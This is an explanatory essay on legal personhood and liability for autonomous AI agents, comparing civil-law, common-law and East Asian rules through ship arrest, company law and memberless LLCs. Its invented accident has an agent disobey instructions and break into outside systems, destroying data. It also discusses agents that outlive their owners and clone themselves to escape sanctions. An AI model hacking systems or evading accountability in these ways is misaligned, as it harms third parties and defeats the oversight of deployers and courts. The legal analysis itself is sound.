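# Legal Personhood and Liability for Autonomous AI Agents in Civil-Law, Common-Law and East Asian Systems

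## What legal personhood is and why it matters for liability

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties under the law. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, while a thing cannot. Every human being is a legal person today, and so are companies, foundations and states, but software is not. For most of the history of computing this hardly mattered, because humans closely directed what programs did. AI agents are less closely directed. They are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, without a human approving each step. Because an agent is not a legal person, it cannot itself be liable when it harms someone, so courts have to identify a legal person who must pay.

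Most legal systems recognise two kinds of person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes natural persons, who have the status simply because they are human, and juridical persons, which have it because the law grants it. French-speaking lawyers call them *personnes physiques* and *personnes morales*. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that "morales" here comes from *mores*, meaning conventions, and does not refer to virtue. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) repeats the traditional account that credits the idea of the juridical person to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 treated a monastery as a *persona ficta*, a made person, with certain rights but no soul.

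The monastery is a useful precedent because it had rights although no one supposed that it could feel. The large debate about whether an AI system might one day deserve personhood for its own sake centers on consciousness, but lawmakers can settle liability without resolving it. Companies became persons because this was convenient for humans, and a legislature could make AI agents persons for the same reason.

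The law treats anything that is not a person as an object. Alexander and colleagues find this division in both the common-law and civil-law traditions, along with a working rule that when an object does damage, responsibility is traced to a person, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a faulty car. If no person is responsible, the event is an "act of God" and the victim bears the loss. For an AI agent, the obvious candidates for responsibility are the developer (the company that built the model or agent) and the deployer (the person or company that put it to work).

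### The parts of the status

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor's *AI as Legal Persons* describes two ways of understanding legal personhood. On the "singularist" view, anything that holds even one right or duty is a legal person, so animals, trees and rivers would qualify wherever a statute protects them. On the "cluster" view, personhood is a large package: the ability to make contracts and own property, protection against harm, access to the courts, and liability for one's own wrongs. A sane adult has the standard package and other persons have reduced versions of it, although people often argue about AI personhood as if it were all or nothing.

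The cluster view is more helpful for liability because, whatever the law calls an agent, a victim needs to know whether it can own anything and whether a court will hear a claim against it. The parts of legal personhood that matter most here are owning, contracting, suing, being sued and being punished. Existing law already grants these in different combinations. A child can own a house, and in many countries a court can order a child to pay for damage, but the child needs a guardian to make most contracts or to start a lawsuit. A company can own, contract and sue, always through humans who act for it. It cannot marry, and Novelli and colleagues point out that EU data protection law gives it no rights.

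Roman law went further in separating the elements of legal personhood. A slave was property and had no legal personality, yet could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. Chesterman cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's description of it as a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman also thinks a legal device from slavery does little to recommend AI personhood, which seems fair. Still, the *peculium* shows that a legal system can provide funds to back an actor's dealings without making that actor a legal person.

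Punishment is the hardest part of legal personhood to transfer to an AI agent. As Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI*, "You cannot put an AI system in jail." Nobody can jail a company either, but a fine costs its shareholders money, and a court can disqualify or imprison its directors. An AI agent has no shareholders or directors who would bear a sanction. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, made a similar point in 2025 when it raised AI personality as a "perhaps radical" option. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission doubted the option would suit every AI system and saw a need for some new mechanism to sanction an AI system that committed a crime. Compensating a victim does not require that mechanism, because a legislature could let an agent own money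 and be sued without granting it any other part of legal personhood.

### The position in late 2026

Blycha and colleagues, writing in November 2026, state that no legal system has yet ascribed personhood to any AI or other autonomous system. They are promoting a public registry for AI agents, so they have an interest in describing the law as incomplete. But Alexander and colleagues, who are not promoting such a scheme, found a year earlier that AI counts as an object wherever the law has ruled on the matter.

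Chesterman calls two apparent exceptions publicity stunts. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a humanoid robot called Sophia, and Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot. The laws on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run largely through software on a blockchain, are more serious. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a DAO act in 2022. Blycha and colleagues call this the closest thing to an exception, but the legal person is the organisation, and any AI system working inside it remains an object.

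Delaware may come closer still with a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", a new type of business that would have an AI agent as its legally recognised manager and that the state would supervise as an experiment (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft in the state legislature. Argentina's government is backing a bill for companies that AI would operate without employees (Bianchi, 2026, *Avanza la ley de empresas sin empleados en Argentina*). But a former head of the country's company regulator told Perfil that AI is "not yet" a legal subject there (*Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia*, 2026).

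Under the Delaware draft, the company would be the legal person and the agent would be its manager. Hoel and Aguirre argue that this distinction is thin and that the agent would get corporate rights in practice. They may well be right about the agent's power, but the distinction still helps a victim, who would know to sue the company and could recover damages from whatever it owns.

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could grant AI this status but none is required to, and that all should refrain for now. If one state did grant it, he expects that others would probably recognise it.

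### Why the new person needs money

If a legislature granted legal personhood to an AI agent, someone harmed by the agent could sue it directly. Whether the victim recovered any money would depend on what the agent owned.

Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". The car would then be what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay what a court awards. The Law Commission also worried that AI persons might serve as "liability shields" for developers, and said that holding AI persons meaningfully accountable would require some way for them to hold funds and assets. It noted, however, that legal personality might fill gaps in responsibility. That argument is strongest where no developer or deployer is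 otherwise liable. Where one is, adding a defendant without assets cannot help the victim and may leave them worse off.

Requiring every AI person to hold a minimum sum would have little effect on its own, according to a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them, each with very little capital. Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still work, but only with substantial additions to the law. It would have to add up liability across all entities under common control and make developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models.

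The law can provide a defendant who can pay more simply, without making the AI agent a legal person, by requiring the deployer or developer to carry insurance or put up security. Chesterman prefers this approach.

### Four ideas about liability

Fault liability is a duty to pay that arises only if the defendant acted carelessly or on purpose. Its main form in common-law countries is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that negligence often decides who pays for accidental harm when no contract settles the matter. Because an AI agent cannot be careless in the legal sense, the court has to look at the conduct of the people and companies involved, including how they tested the agent, what access they gave it and whether anyone was watching it.

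Strict liability is a duty to pay without proof of fault. The usual examples are the liability of animal owners and of makers of defective products. The claimant still has to prove that the animal or the defect caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the rule covers.

Vicarious liability is the duty of an employer or other principal to pay for a wrong committed by someone working for them. For example, a delivery company pays for the harm caused when its driver runs a red light. The doctrine requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) says the Taskforce has Ministry of Justice support and clarifies how English law treats new technology. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the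 tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concluded that AI has no legal personality, so nobody is vicariously liable for its acts as such.

Vicarious liability is also the one way personhood might help a victim even if the agent owned nothing. An employer can be liable for a wrong its driver commits on the job, so the victim can recover compensation even if the driver has no money. If an AI agent could commit wrongs in its own name, its deployer might be liable for them in the same way. But a legislature can reach that result directly, by attribution, which means treating the agent's act as the deployer's own.

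Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. For example, if a digger cuts a public power cable and a nearby factory stands idle for a day, the factory loses a day's profit even though none of its property was damaged. Courts worry that such claims could multiply without limit, and legal systems differ considerably in how far they allow them outside contract. AI agents work mostly on data and online services, so much of the harm they cause is likely to be pure economic loss.

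### Three groups of legal systems

Civil-law systems are based on codes, broad statutes that set out private law as a whole and owe much to Roman law. The French and German codes are the two most influential, and Argentina belongs to the same tradition. In common-law systems, including England, Australia and most of the United States, judges have built much of liability law case by case, and statutes add to it or override it.

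"East Asian" is only a regional label for the third group, Japan, South Korea and China. All three have codified private law with strong German influence. The drafters of Japan's Civil Code, in force since 1898, relied heavily on drafts of the German code and, to a lesser extent, on French law. South Korea's code, in force since 1960, followed German and Japanese models. China's Civil Code has been in force only since 2021, but many of its concepts came from Germany in the early twentieth century, partly through Japan, and Soviet law later influenced Chinese law too. Hong Kong, in the same region, applies the common law. On paper, then, Japanese and South Korean private law is closer to German law than German law is to English law. A claim that East Asian law treats AI agents distinctively would need to be supported by a specific rule or judgment that differs.

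### An invented accident

One hypothetical case makes the legal systems easier to compare. A trading company with 50,000 euros in assets deploys a purchasing agent built by a solvent foreign developer. Against its instructions, the agent breaks into outside computer systems, as real agents did in 2026. It destroys a private person's data, which will cost 20,000 euros to restore. It also stops a wholesaler's ordering system without damaging it, and the wholesaler loses 300,000 euros in profit. Neither victim has a contract with anyone involved.

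Each detail tests a different rule. The agent disobeyed, so the company will say that the act was not its own. Without contracts, both victims must rely on the general law of liability. The wholesaler's loss is purely economic, and the private person's may be too in a system that does not treat data as property. Only the developer can pay everyone, but it is abroad and did not choose this use of its product.

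How much each claimant recovers depends on the liable party's assets as well as on the liability rules. This example assumes that the company has no other creditors, that the two claims rank equally and that the proceedings cost nothing. If the company alone is liable, and for both losses, its 50,000 euros must cover claims of 320,000. The private person gets 3,125 euros and the wholesaler 46,875. If the law refuses the wholesaler's claim as pure economic loss, the private person gets the full 20,000 and the company keeps 30,000. The rule on the wholesaler's lost profit therefore decides whether the private person can afford to restore their data. The company's owners add nothing in either case, because limited liability caps their loss at what they invested. Both claimants are paid in full if the developer is liable for both losses, and get nothing if the agent is a legal person that is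 solely liable and has no assets.

The questions for each legal system are who owes what, under which rule, and who is actually paid. The last question is separate because winning a judgment doesn't guarantee payment. If the wholesaler wins its full claim of 300,000 euros against a company that has 50,000, it is still at least 250,000 euros short.

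## Ships: suing the vessel instead of the owner

Shipping law makes judgments easier to collect by letting the claimant sue the ship itself. Common-law countries call this an action in rem, a lawsuit against a thing, which is usually a ship but can be cargo. An ordinary lawsuit against a person or company is an action in personam. A ship is valuable and must eventually come into port, while its owner may be a foreign company with no other assets in the country. Some advocates of legal personhood for AI agents cite ships as a precedent, so it matters how much of this system depends on treating the ship as a person.

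### From claim to payment

The claim must be of a kind that admiralty law (the law of shipping disputes) recognises, such as collision damage, unpaid wages or a reward for salvage. The claimant files a writ and serves it on the ship. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Australian Admiralty Law*, service in Australia means fixing a sealed copy to the mast or another conspicuous spot, such as the bridge window. The claimant can apply for the ship's arrest as soon as the writ is filed. Nobody may move an arrested ship, which serves as security for the claim.

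A ship under arrest earns nothing, so its owner has a strong reason to offer other security instead. Legal Authority (1992) reproduces an Indian case in which a foreign company with no place of business in India objected that an Indian court could not hear a claim against its ship. The court had arrested the ship when it entered the port of Visakhapatnam, and released it once the owner provided a bank guarantee, under which the claimant could then seek payment.

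If the owner comes to court to defend the ship, the claim also becomes a claim against the owner personally. Corcione (2013), in *Bring the vessel to court*, explains that the claimant can then reach the owner's other assets if the ship is worth less than the claim. If the owner stays away, the court can sell the ship. All claims against the ship then become claims against the sale money, and the claimant gets at most a share of it.

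The court pays creditors from that money in order of priority. The CML CMI Database gives the usual Australian order, which follows English practice. The court's costs of arrest and sale come first, then the legal costs of the party who made the arrest, then maritime liens, then mortgages, then other claims against the ship. Courts can depart from this order when justice requires it. Suppose a ship sells for 1,000,000 euros and the costs come to 100,000. A collision victim with a maritime lien is owed 600,000, a bank with a mortgage 500,000 and a fuel supplier without a lien 100,000. The victim gets the full 600,000, the bank gets the remaining 300,000 and the supplier gets nothing.

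A maritime lien is a right to be paid out of the ship. It arises when the collision or other event occurs, without registration, and survives a sale to a buyer who knew nothing about it. Only some claims give rise to a lien. Corcione distinguishes these from the larger group that allow an action in rem only if the claimant can show a link to someone's personal liability.

### The ship as wrongdoer

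American courts went furthest in treating the ship itself as the wrongdoer, and two of the leading cases concerned piracy. *The Palmyra* (1827), a US Supreme Court case, involved an armed brig captured by the US navy. The brig's crew had plundered two vessels while sailing under a Spanish privateer's commission. The brig's lawyer argued that the government could not take the vessel until a court had convicted the offenders. Justice Joseph Story disagreed, writing that in this type of proceeding the thing is "primarily considered as the offender", so forfeiture did not depend on a conviction. The claimants still got the brig back, because the judges disagreed about the facts, which left in place a lower court's ruling for the claimants.

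In June 1840, the brig *Malek Adhel* left New York on an ordinary trading voyage, and within a week its captain, Joseph Nunez, began attacking other vessels. The government accepted that the owners had neither planned nor authorised the attacks, but they still lost the ship in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844). Justice Story justified this on practical grounds, writing that acting against the vessel was "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong" or of securing compensation for the victim. He also quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had conceded that inanimate matter can commit no offence but reasoned that the crew animates a ship and the master guides it. The court returned the cargo, which belonged to the same owners, so their loss was limited to the value of the ship.

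Neither case compensated a victim, since the piracy statute gave forfeited ships to the government and the captors. Compensation was the issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The China* (1868). A New York statute required foreign ships to take a licensed local pilot, and the first pilot to offer had the right to the job. In July 1863 the British steamer *China* left New York under such a pilot, and his gross mismanagement caused the steamer to hit and sink the brig *Kentucky*. The *China*'s owners argued that they should not pay for the fault of a pilot the law had forced on them.

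The court held the ship liable because the ship's responsibility came from maritime law and did not depend on whether the pilot was the owner's servant. The collision had created a lien that stayed with the ship no matter who came to hold it. The court also worried that a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", because pilots could rarely afford to pay for a sunken ship. Victims of the worst accidents would then be the least likely to be compensated.

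Thirty-three years later, in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a suit against a shipowner. The French liner *La Bretagne*, also under a compulsory New York pilot, had struck a pier in December 1892 and done more than $13,000 in damage. The pilot alone was at fault. The pier's owner sued the shipping company personally, at common law, and lost. The common law holds a shipowner liable for a servant because the shipowner chooses the servant and gives the orders, and the company had done neither. The pier's owner could not rely on *The China* because admiralty courts did not hear claims for damage on land until Congress changed the law in 1948.

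The two pilot cases show that making the ship liable can let a claimant recover when the owner is not personally liable. In most collisions the owner is personally liable for the crew's mistakes, and arresting the ship only makes payment more certain. But in *The China* there would have been nobody worth suing if the ship itself had not been liable. The owner still bore the cost, by losing the ship or paying to get it back.

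Lawmakers later solved the pilot problem more simply. The 1910 Brussels convention on collisions removed the defence that the pilot was compulsory, and Britain's Pilotage Act 1913 did the same. The owner is now liable for the pilot as if the owner had chosen him. This is attribution, and it helps the victim more than the American rule does because the claim is no longer limited to the value of one ship, although separate statutes cap many shipping claims.

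### Holmes and the guilty thing

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, thought the liability of ships had much older roots. In *The Common Law* (1881), he linked it to noxal surrender in Roman law. When a slave or an animal did harm, the owner could either pay for the damage or hand over the slave or animal to the victim. He also linked it to the English deodand, under which the Crown took the object that had killed someone, such as a cart, or its value. Parliament abolished the deodand in 1846, after juries began using it against railway companies.

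On Holmes's account, these rules began as revenge against the thing that did the harm. People later forgot the motive but kept the rules, and lawyers supplied sensible reasons for them. Ships were the best surviving example, partly because people readily speak of a ship as if it were alive. In his example, the owner of a leased ship could lose it after a collision, even though the owner had no control over the captain and was not at fault.

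The link to the deodand is doubtful, because deodand money went to the Crown rather than the victim's family, and by tradition there was no deodand for deaths on the high seas. The court in *The China* instead traced the rule to medieval trade, when owners could free themselves from a debt by abandoning the ship to their creditors. In effect that is close to noxal surrender, whether or not one descended from the other. Any surrender rule compensates claimants only up to the value of what the owner gives up, and a deployer who could settle every claim by handing over a copy of an AI agent would lose very little.

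### England drops the fiction

English judges never accepted the result in *The China*. By the 1860s they held that a ship could not be liable unless its owners were. But they still described an action in rem as a claim against the ship until the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided *Republic of India v India Steamship (No 2)* in 1997 (reported in 1998).

The case began with a fire on the *Indian Grace*, which was carrying munitions from Sweden to India in 1987. The crew threw some shells overboard, and the Indian government said heat had ruined the rest. It first sued the shipowner in India over the missing shells alone. Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd* puts the resulting judgment at about 7,200 pounds. The government also brought an action in rem in England for the whole cargo, worth about 2.6 million pounds, and served the writ on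 another of the owner's ships.

A 1982 statute bars a second lawsuit in England on the same cause of action between the same parties after a foreign court has ruled for the claimant. India argued that the parties were different because it had sued a company in India and a ship in England. Lord Steyn rejected this argument, and the other judges agreed with him. He said that the ship as defendant was "always a fiction", which had helped the admiralty court defend its jurisdiction against rival courts but had served its purpose. In substance, the owners were defendants from the time the claimant served the writ, so the second lawsuit failed.

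Corcione criticises the decision because it does not explain how a maritime lien can bind a later buyer who owes the claimant nothing. Lord Steyn acknowledged the difficulty but left liens out of his analysis. Not every common-law country has accepted the ruling, and in *Pan Australia Shipping Pty Ltd v The Ship 'Comandate'* (2006) the Federal Court of Australia still named the ship as the defendant. But Corcione also cites the view that the United States is almost alone in keeping the full doctrine that the ship is a wrongdoer in its own right.

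### Liens and arrest in France, Germany, Japan and China

According to Corcione, civil-law countries have no action in rem, and every lawsuit there is against a person. A creditor can still arrest a ship, because it is the owner's property and is within reach. French law allows one type of arrest to hold the ship as security and another to sell it after judgment. The debt need not relate to the ship. French law also gives collision victims and some other creditors a privilege over the ship that ranks ahead of mortgages.

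Germany's Commercial Code gives certain creditors a statutory lien on the ship. The lien secures crew wages, salvage, and non-contractual claims for injury to people or damage to property from the ship's use. It holds against anyone who possesses the ship and ranks ahead of mortgages. To enforce it, the creditor sues the owner or operator for an order requiring them to permit the ship's sale. The code separately makes the owner liable for the faults of the crew and of a pilot on board. Under German law, the owners of the *Kentucky* would therefore have had a personal claim as well as a lien.

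Japan has similar liens, partly in its Commercial Code and partly in its statute on limiting shipowners' liability. A lienholder can ask a court to auction the ship without first winning a judgment against the owner. China's Maritime Code of 1992 gave a lien for wages, personal injury, port charges, salvage and property damage from wrongs committed in operating the ship. Creditors had to enforce the lien by having a court arrest the ship. The lien survived a sale, but the buyer could ask a court to publish a notice, after which creditors had sixty days to act. China adopted a revised Maritime Code in October 2025, which has been in force since 1 May 2026, so the 1992 rules are a guide to the Chinese approach but not to the current wording.

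These rules also suggest an answer to the puzzle that Lord Steyn left open. A mortgage on a house still binds the house after a sale, even if the buyer never borrowed anything, but it does not make the house a person. A maritime lien can bind a ship in the same way. There is no distinct East Asian approach here. Japan and China, like France and Germany, treat the ship as an asset and look for a human or company that owes the debt.

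### What a court could seize from an AI agent

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes applying the maritime model to AI agents. It describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms someone, there is no owner to sue. The paper argues that maritime law faced a similar problem when shipowners were far away or hid behind shell companies, and solved it by making the ship a defendant. Under the proposal, a court could likewise seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

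Courts can arrest a ship without treating it as a legal person. France and Germany do this, and England kept the procedure after giving up the fiction that the ship is a person. Claimants everywhere need a valuable object that a court can physically hold. It is much less clear what that object would be for an AI agent.

The model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model, are the closest equivalent to a ship's hull. Most deployers do not have them. They pay to use a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so a claimant would find nothing to arrest at the deployer's office. A seized copy of weights that are free to download has no resale value. Secret weights may be worth a great deal, but they belong to the developer, and a forced sale could destroy the secrecy that makes them valuable. The German and Japanese civil codes also define a "thing"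 as a physical object, so a lien on weights in those countries would need new legislation.

Computing hardware is physical and easy to sell, but it often belongs to a cloud company that rents it to many customers at once. Ship law sometimes makes an innocent owner pay for what a customer did, as in Holmes's example of the leased ship. Doing the same to cloud companies would give victims a solvent company to recover from and give the companies a reason to vet their customers. But seizing the machines would interrupt the work of everyone else using them, and the agent might have moved to another data center before the marshal arrived.

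Money is the most promising target. A bank can freeze an account on a court's order, and so can a company that holds cryptocurrency for its customers. A wallet is harder to seize when only its owner has the secret key, because a court can declare the coins forfeit but can't move them without the key. In 2020 the US government brought an action in rem against roughly 69,000 bitcoin connected with Silk Road, an online drug market. It controlled the coins because the person who held them had agreed to hand them over. If only an AI agent has the key, there is no person to pressure into handing over the coins.

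### Copies

Arresting a ship stops it from doing more damage, pushes the owner to offer security and preserves something the court can sell. All three effects depend on there being only one ship. If a court seizes one copy of an AI agent, another can continue the same work. The deployer loses little and has no reason to post a guarantee, and few people would bid for software they can get elsewhere.

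Copying also makes it hard to say what a lien would attach to. If it covered only the running copy that caused the harm, the deployer could delete that copy and start a new one. If it covered every copy of the same model, it could burden millions of users uninvolved in the accident. This problem rarely arises in shipping law, because a ship remains the same ship after a new owner renames it.

Leibo and colleagues recognise the problem and compare a cloned agent to a "phoenix company", a new company that takes over an old one's business and leaves its debts behind. They propose creating artificial scarcity by requiring an agent to hold a registered title, which a court could seize, to take part in the economy. Records of which agent created which would let regulators trace copies, and new agents from an operator under sanctions might start on probation. Companies that provide the underlying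 models would check credentials and refuse service to agents under sanctions.

Leibo and colleagues may be right that such a system could put an agent out of business, but it would do less to compensate victims. A title has a sale price only if titles are limited in number and transferable, and Leibo and colleagues favor identities that stay with one agent so that nobody can buy a clean record. Compensation would have to come from the capital or insurance that they also suggest requiring. The system would also depend on the cooperation of model providers, and an agent that runs on freely available weights and its own hardware does not need them.

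In the invented accident, a lien on the purchasing agent's software would be worth almost nothing to either victim, but a lien on money set aside for the agent could be worth much more. Suppose the trading company's 50,000 euros are in an account from which the agent makes its purchases, and a bank has security over the account for a loan of 40,000. The bank is paid first, leaving 10,000 for the victims, of which the private person gets 625 and the wholesaler 9,375. If the victims had a lien that ranked ahead of the bank's security, as collision victims' liens do, they would get 3,125 and 46,875, and the bank would get nothing. If the lien covered only injury and property damage, like the German one, and the court counted the lost data as property, the private person would get the full 20,000, the bank 30,000 and the wholesaler nothing.

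This priority over banks is probably the part of ship law most worth copying. However, the company could defeat it by keeping the agent's account nearly empty, unless the law also required a minimum balance. A shipowner cannot do the same, because a ship that can carry cargo is worth something.

Arrest could also help against the foreign developer. German courts can sometimes hear a claim against a defendant from outside the EU because the defendant has assets in Germany, and money that German customers owe the developer could count as an asset there. The victims would still have to show that the developer was liable to them.

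## Companies: separate assets and limited liability

A company, unlike a working ship, can be worth nothing. It has its own assets and debts, and two rules keep its assets separate from its owners'. The owners' personal creditors cannot take the company's assets, and limited liability stops the company's creditors from taking the owners' assets. If an AI agent runs a company and harms someone, the victim's claim is normally against the company's assets, so their value matters more than whether the manager is human.

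### From the peculium to Salomon

The Roman *peculium*, the fund that a slave could trade with, limited the master's liability in a similar way. The master legally owned the fund. If the slave failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the master, but only for what the fund was worth after the master had deducted anything the slave owed him. But a master who had ordered the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop, owed the whole debt. A master who only knew that the slave was trading with the fund had to share it with the other creditors, without first deducting what the slave owed him.

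These rules covered only contracts. When a slave injured someone, noxal surrender applied instead, regardless of how much the fund contained. The *peculium* is therefore a precedent for limiting liability for an AI agent's trading debts, but a poor one for limiting what its accident victims can recover.

The leading modern case is *Salomon v Salomon & Co* (1897). Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, sold his business to a new company in 1892. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. The company owed him 10,000 pounds as part of the price, secured on its assets. The company soon failed, and the lower courts held Salomon responsible for its debts. The House of Lords reversed this, ruling that the company was a separate person even though one man controlled it, and that his secured debt was valid. His claim therefore ranked ahead of those of ordinary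 suppliers, who got nothing, whereas a Roman master who knew about his slave's trading would have had to share the assets with the other creditors.

Lord Macnaghten, one of the judges, thought the suppliers had only themselves to blame because they had chosen to trust the company. That reasoning doesn't apply to people whose computers an AI agent breaks into, because they never chose to deal with the company.

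### Fiction or real entity

Nineteenth-century German scholars disagreed about what kind of person a company is. Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only humans can really have a will, and that the law creates other persons by fiction so that they can own property. Such a person needs humans to act for it, much as a small child needs a guardian. Savigny concluded that it cannot commit a wrong, because it has no will. Otto von Gierke replied that associations are real entities with a will, and that a board acts for a company as a hand acts for a body, so a wrong committed by the board is the company's own.

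Courts did not follow Savigny strictly. If they had, victims could not have sued companies for wrongs. Germany's Civil Code makes an association liable for harm that its board or other appointed representatives cause in carrying out their duties, and German courts apply the same rule to companies. This is the result Gierke wanted, but the Code's drafters declined to choose between the two theories. English courts held companies vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs without settling what a company is. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed in 1926 that courts and legislators sometimes manage "without any conception or theory at all".

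German law partly reflects Gierke's idea. An employer can escape liability for an ordinary employee by proving careful selection and supervision, but a company has no such defence for its board. Who pays can therefore depend on whether the person who caused the harm counts as part of the company or as its helper. A German court would have to decide which of these rules is the better analogy for an AI agent, and it could not derive the answer from either theory of the company.

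### Who may run a company

Most company law requires at least one human director. A UK company needs only one, and its other directors can be companies. Germany requires every managing director of a GmbH (a private limited company) and every member of a public company's management board to be a human with full legal capacity. Every director of a Delaware corporation must also be human.

Japan does not allow a company to be a director of a stock company. A company that manages a *godo kaisha*, the Japanese equivalent of a limited liability company, must appoint a human to carry out its management duties. A Chinese company must have a legal representative, who is a director or manager whose acts in the company's name bind it.

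The American limited liability company (LLC) has looser rules. Its owners (members) set its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. They can make another company its manager and require its decisions to follow almost any procedure. Even so, Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, doubted that an AI agent could form an LLC by itself, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

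Humans can still let software make the decisions. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. A human director of such a business might do little except sign documents.

The signature still matters because directors have duties of care. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorise an agent that might exceed its instructions unless its authority is limited and can be revoked. But a director who breaches this duty generally owes compensation to the company, so victims benefit only if the company, or its liquidator after it fails, recovers the money.

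### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a company with no human in control. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the method in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
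3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The software could then make contracts and own property in the company's name. The software would need to be able to hire a lawyer, or have one on retainer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. The state could still regulate the company or try to have it dissolved.

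Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects to the last step and thinks courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had gone. The uniform act that many states have adopted partly supports Scherer, since it dissolves an LLC after ninety consecutive days without members. However, this rule is not among those the act says an operating agreement cannot change. Bayern also addresses a different concern, drawn from work by Lauren Scholz, that an agreement to follow software might be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

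Bayern also has fallback methods. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each LLC's only member is the other. Or human members could stay but be bound by an agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to change anything. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern points out that one cooperative human is enough anyway, because everyone accepts that an LLC can have a single member.

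A single owner who never interferes gives the software almost as much freedom as it would have in a memberless company, so the memberless company is less important than it first appears. But if there is an owner, a court might, in unusual cases, order the owner to pay the victim.

Scherer and Bayern disagreed about how a court would rule. Rulings on unregistered blockchain organisations do not settle the matter, because those organisations never became companies. If one state's courts accepted the method, Bayern expects that other states would recognise the resulting companies, since states usually leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that created it.

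Wyoming's 2021 statute on blockchain-run organisations (DAOs) gives software a formal role in running a company. As first passed, it let a DAO register as "algorithmically managed" if its smart contracts (blockchain programs that carry out an agreement automatically) could be updated. Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021), a law firm's guide, explains that the company must identify itself as a DAO in its name and appoint a registered agent with a street address, so a claimant knows where to send court papers.

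Wyoming's ordinary LLC law fills the gaps in the DAO statute. Dilendorf notes that if a company loses all its members, the last member or that person's legal representative has a role in bringing in a new one within ninety days. Wyoming thus allows software to manage a company but still expects the company to have members, and it sets no minimum capital.

### Why a company with few assets takes too little care

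Limited liability affects how careful a company is as well as whether it can pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000,000 euros of harm, and a precaution costing 5,000 euros a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected annual harm from 10,000 euros to 2,000, a saving of 8,000 euros.

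A company with 50,000 euros in assets can lose at most that amount. Its expected loss is 500 euros without the precaution and 100 with it. The precaution would therefore save the company 400 euros but cost 5,000, which is not worthwhile even if the company is certain to be found liable after an accident. The company would need at least 625,000 euros in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile, since 0.8% of 625,000 is 5,000.

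| Company's assets | Expected loss without precaution | Expected loss with precaution | Saving to the company | Worth 5,000 euros? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 | No |
| 625,000 | 6,250 | 1,250 | 5,000 | Break-even |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | Yes |

This assumes that whoever makes the decision wants to keep the company's money. Human owners normally do, but in a memberless company that would depend on how the founder had set up the software. A system that put no value on the company's assets might skip the precaution however rich the company was.

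### Many companies, one model

The incentive to take precautions is even weaker when an owner can create companies cheaply. Suppose the owner of the company with 625,000 euros, which just breaks even on the precaution, divides it into five companies with 125,000 each, without withdrawing any money. Each does a fifth of the work, carries a fifth of the risk of an accident and would pay a fifth of the cost of the precaution. An accident would still do 1,000,000 euros of harm, but the victim could now collect only 125,000. Taking the precaution would save the five companies together 1,000 euros in expected damages, down from 5,000, so none of them would take it.

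This is why Zucca doubts that a minimum sum for each entity would achieve much. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, splitting a business into just a few entities preserves most of the protection from liability.

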